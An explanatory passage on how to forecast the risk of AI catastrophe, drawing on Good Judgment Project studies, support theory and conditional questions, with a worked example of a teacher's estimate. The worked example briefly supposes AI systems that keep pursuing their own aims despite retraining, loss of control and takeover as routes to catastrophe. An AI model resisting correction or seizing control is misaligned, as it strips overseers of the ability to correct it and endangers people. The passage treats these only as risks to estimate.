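Researchers know a good deal about how to improve forecasts when the outcomes can be checked. Much of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a series of tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015. Its volunteers forecast events such as changes of government, usually a few months ahead. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned some volunteers to a 45-minute course in probability and some to teams. The course taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

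The table gives average Brier scores in the first year, for forecasts made in the middle of the period when a question was open. Lower scores are better. The project used the doubled version of the score, so always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question would get 0.5.

| How people worked | No training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone, but shown other people's forecasts | 0.39 | 0.34 |
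| In a team | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Training improved the scores of people working alone by 10%, and working in a team improved the scores of untrained people by about 18%. People with both did 25% better than people with neither. Over the project's four years, the gain from training ranged from 6% to 12%. Training and teams also improved calibration. According to *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, forecasters were overconfident by about 3 percentage points, and training and teams together cut this to 1 point.

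These volunteers all had a university degree and had completed two hours of tests to take part, so training might help a typical member of the public more or less than it helped them. Nor did training help with every surprise. In September 2011 the forecasters had to say whether a clash with government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best of them started from the base rate, about 20%, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the trained teams got a worse score (1.44) than untrained people working alone (1.31). A sensible method can leave people more wrong about a rare event, though one question isn't enough to conclude that the training was bad.

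The effect of practice is harder to isolate, because every forecaster could see their own scores. Mellers and colleagues note that weather forecasters, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, who all get clear, repeated feedback, are also well calibrated. Having taken part the year before made no significant difference to accuracy. A later overview by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, reports that frequent revision was the strongest behavioural sign of a good forecaster. Superforecasters made nearly eight forecasts per question, compared with one or two for others.

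A lay person could learn whether she is generally overconfident by making 100 forecasts about elections, prices and new AI models and checking the results, but nobody can practise forecasting AI catastrophes this way.

Averaging needs no feedback, and it improved accuracy in the XPT too, but someone has to choose which average to use. Suppose five friends put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 30%. The mean is 7.6% and the median is 2%. The Good Judgment Project's best method began with the geometric mean of the odds, which here gives 2.1%. But if anyone answers zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the others answer.

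The project's full method beat a simple mean by up to 60%. It gave more weight to people who had been accurate or had worked hard, and adjusted the result using known outcomes, which don't exist for AI catastrophe. Averaging cancels only the errors that differ from person to person. If all five friends got their ideas from the same film, the average will repeat the film's mistakes.

### Methods that need no outcome

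Some methods work by exposing contradictions and hidden assumptions, so a person can use them without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. But they can't prove that the final estimate is right.

Starting from several reference classes is the best supported of these methods on ordinary questions. The Good Judgment Project asked trained forecasters which principles they had used for each forecast, and using reference classes was the principle most clearly linked to accuracy. With AI, a person who tries three classes has to say how well each one fits, and other people can then dispute her reasoning.

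Conditional questions tie a distant estimate to something the forecaster will be able to observe, but good ones are hard to find. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI and existential risk, and turned their answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of the risk of extinction by AI. The researchers scored each question against a hypothetical perfect question, whose answer would reveal now whether AI will cause extinction.

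The best question, worth 6.3% of the perfect question, asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. A well-known bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, was worth 0.27%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones on forecasting sites. The sample was only eight people answering quickly, but the result suggests that a lay person should watch for actual harm and how governments handle it, more than for the next impressive demonstration. Karger and colleagues warn that early signs help only if they really are precursors of the catastrophe.

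Answering in two formats tests whether a person has an opinion about the size of the risk. If she says 3% and then "1 in 100,000", her answers differ by a factor of 3,000, and at least one of them doesn't express what she thinks. Averaging them would hide the problem. She can instead compare the catastrophe with runs of coin tosses, which cover the whole scale. Five heads in a row has a chance of about 3%, ten about 0.1% and twenty about one in a million. Examples can influence people, as they did in the XPT's survey, so she should go through the list once from each end. Karger, who has spent years collecting such forecasts, said in 2024 that researchers don't know how to elicit very low probabilities.

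### Why splitting can inflate the total

Another common piece of advice is to split a vague danger into scenarios and judge each one. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained in 1994 why this can push the total up. According to their support theory, people judge descriptions of events, and a more detailed description brings more evidence to mind. If s(A) is the support a person finds for one description and s(B) the support she finds for the alternative, the probability she gives to A is:

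s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Tversky and Koehler asked some students for the probability that a randomly chosen American death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53% when students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately. About 92% of deaths were natural and 8% unnatural, so splitting the categories made the estimates more accurate for natural causes but less accurate for unnatural ones. Splitting a rare catastrophe into its possible causes could likewise make people's estimates less accurate.

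Suppose a man finds 2 units of support for "an AI catastrophe" and 98 for "no AI catastrophe", so he estimates the risk at 2%. A friend then asks him about engineered pathogens, attacks on infrastructure, a takeover and any other kind of AI catastrophe. He finds 5 units of support for these in total, so his estimate rises to 5/103, or 4.9%, although he has learned nothing new. If he also lists reasons a catastrophe might not happen, such as slow progress, working safeguards or timely laws, support for "no AI catastrophe" might grow from 98 to 150 units. His estimate would then fall to 5/155, or 3.2%.

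Judging a risk without splitting it into parts can also lead to error. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When they left out several important branches, people didn't raise their estimate for "all other problems" enough to make up for the missing ones. Someone who judges AI catastrophe as a whole may likewise forget routes to it that would worry her if they were mentioned. It makes sense to judge the whole first, then the ways a catastrophe could happen and the ways it could be avoided, and to try to resolve any difference between the estimates.

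### From a first guess to a range

The following example combines these methods. The teacher's figures are all invented to show the procedure, and another careful person could reach quite a different estimate.

A teacher first estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%. Asked to give it as "1 in X", she says 1 in 5,000, which is 150 times lower. She then compares the catastrophe with runs of coin flips. Ten heads in a row (about 0.1%) would surprise her more than the catastrophe, and five (about 3%) would surprise her slightly less, so her estimate should fall between 0.1% and 3%. She drops the 1 in 5,000 because she realises she only meant "very unlikely", but she would have had to keep it if she could have given a reason for it.

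She then tries three reference classes. She estimates the risk at 0.1% based on past technologies, 3% based on past warnings of mass death, and 30% based on encounters with a more capable rival. She gives these classes weights of 70%, 25% and 5% according to how well she thinks AI fits each, which gives 0.07% + 0.75% + 1.5%, or about 2.3%. If she cuts the weight of the rival class to 1% and gives the rest to technology, the result is 1.1%, and if she raises it to 15% at technology's expense, it is 5.3%. Evidence that AI systems keep pursuing their own aims after developers try to train them not to would move her towards the higher figure, while several generations of capable systems that reliably accept correction would move her towards the lower one.

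When she splits the catastrophe by its main cause, she gives 1.5% to an engineered pathogen, 1.5% to a loss of control, 1% to war or attacks on infrastructure and 0.5% to anything else. The total is 4.5%, nearly twice her previous figure. She then lists what could prevent each one, decides that she had underrated vaccines, human operators and rival AIs, and takes half a percentage point off each of the three named causes, which leaves 3%. A demonstration that AI can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus should raise her figure for an engineered pathogen, and effective controls on who can order synthetic DNA should lower it. Neither should change her figure for loss of control much.

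Next she picks an event to watch for: by 2035, an AI kills at least 1,000 people and governments fail to respond effectively. She gives this a 10% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 12% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Her total is 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 2%, or 3%, which matches the figure she got from splitting. If the two had disagreed, she would have had to change one of her numbers. She writes the numbers down with the date.

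Finally, she looks at what other people think. The XPT's superforecasters gave 2.13% for the same outcome and date, while LEAP's experts gave 5%, or 10% if AI progresses rapidly. These groups have read many of the same arguments, so she doesn't treat their estimates as independent. They don't change her central figure, but she expects fast progress and can't rule out that the experts understand its dangers better than she does. She settles on about 3%, with a range from 1% to 10%. The range covers the answers she could defend under different assumptions, but she has no grounds for claiming a 90% chance that it contains the truth. She would move towards 10% if AI kept advancing quickly while attempts to control it failed, and towards 1% if the experts lowered their own estimates after years of living with very capable systems.

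Her central estimate is the same as her first guess. But when a friend tells her about a frightening incident, she can now check which of her numbers it affects and by how much, instead of only feeling more or less afraid.
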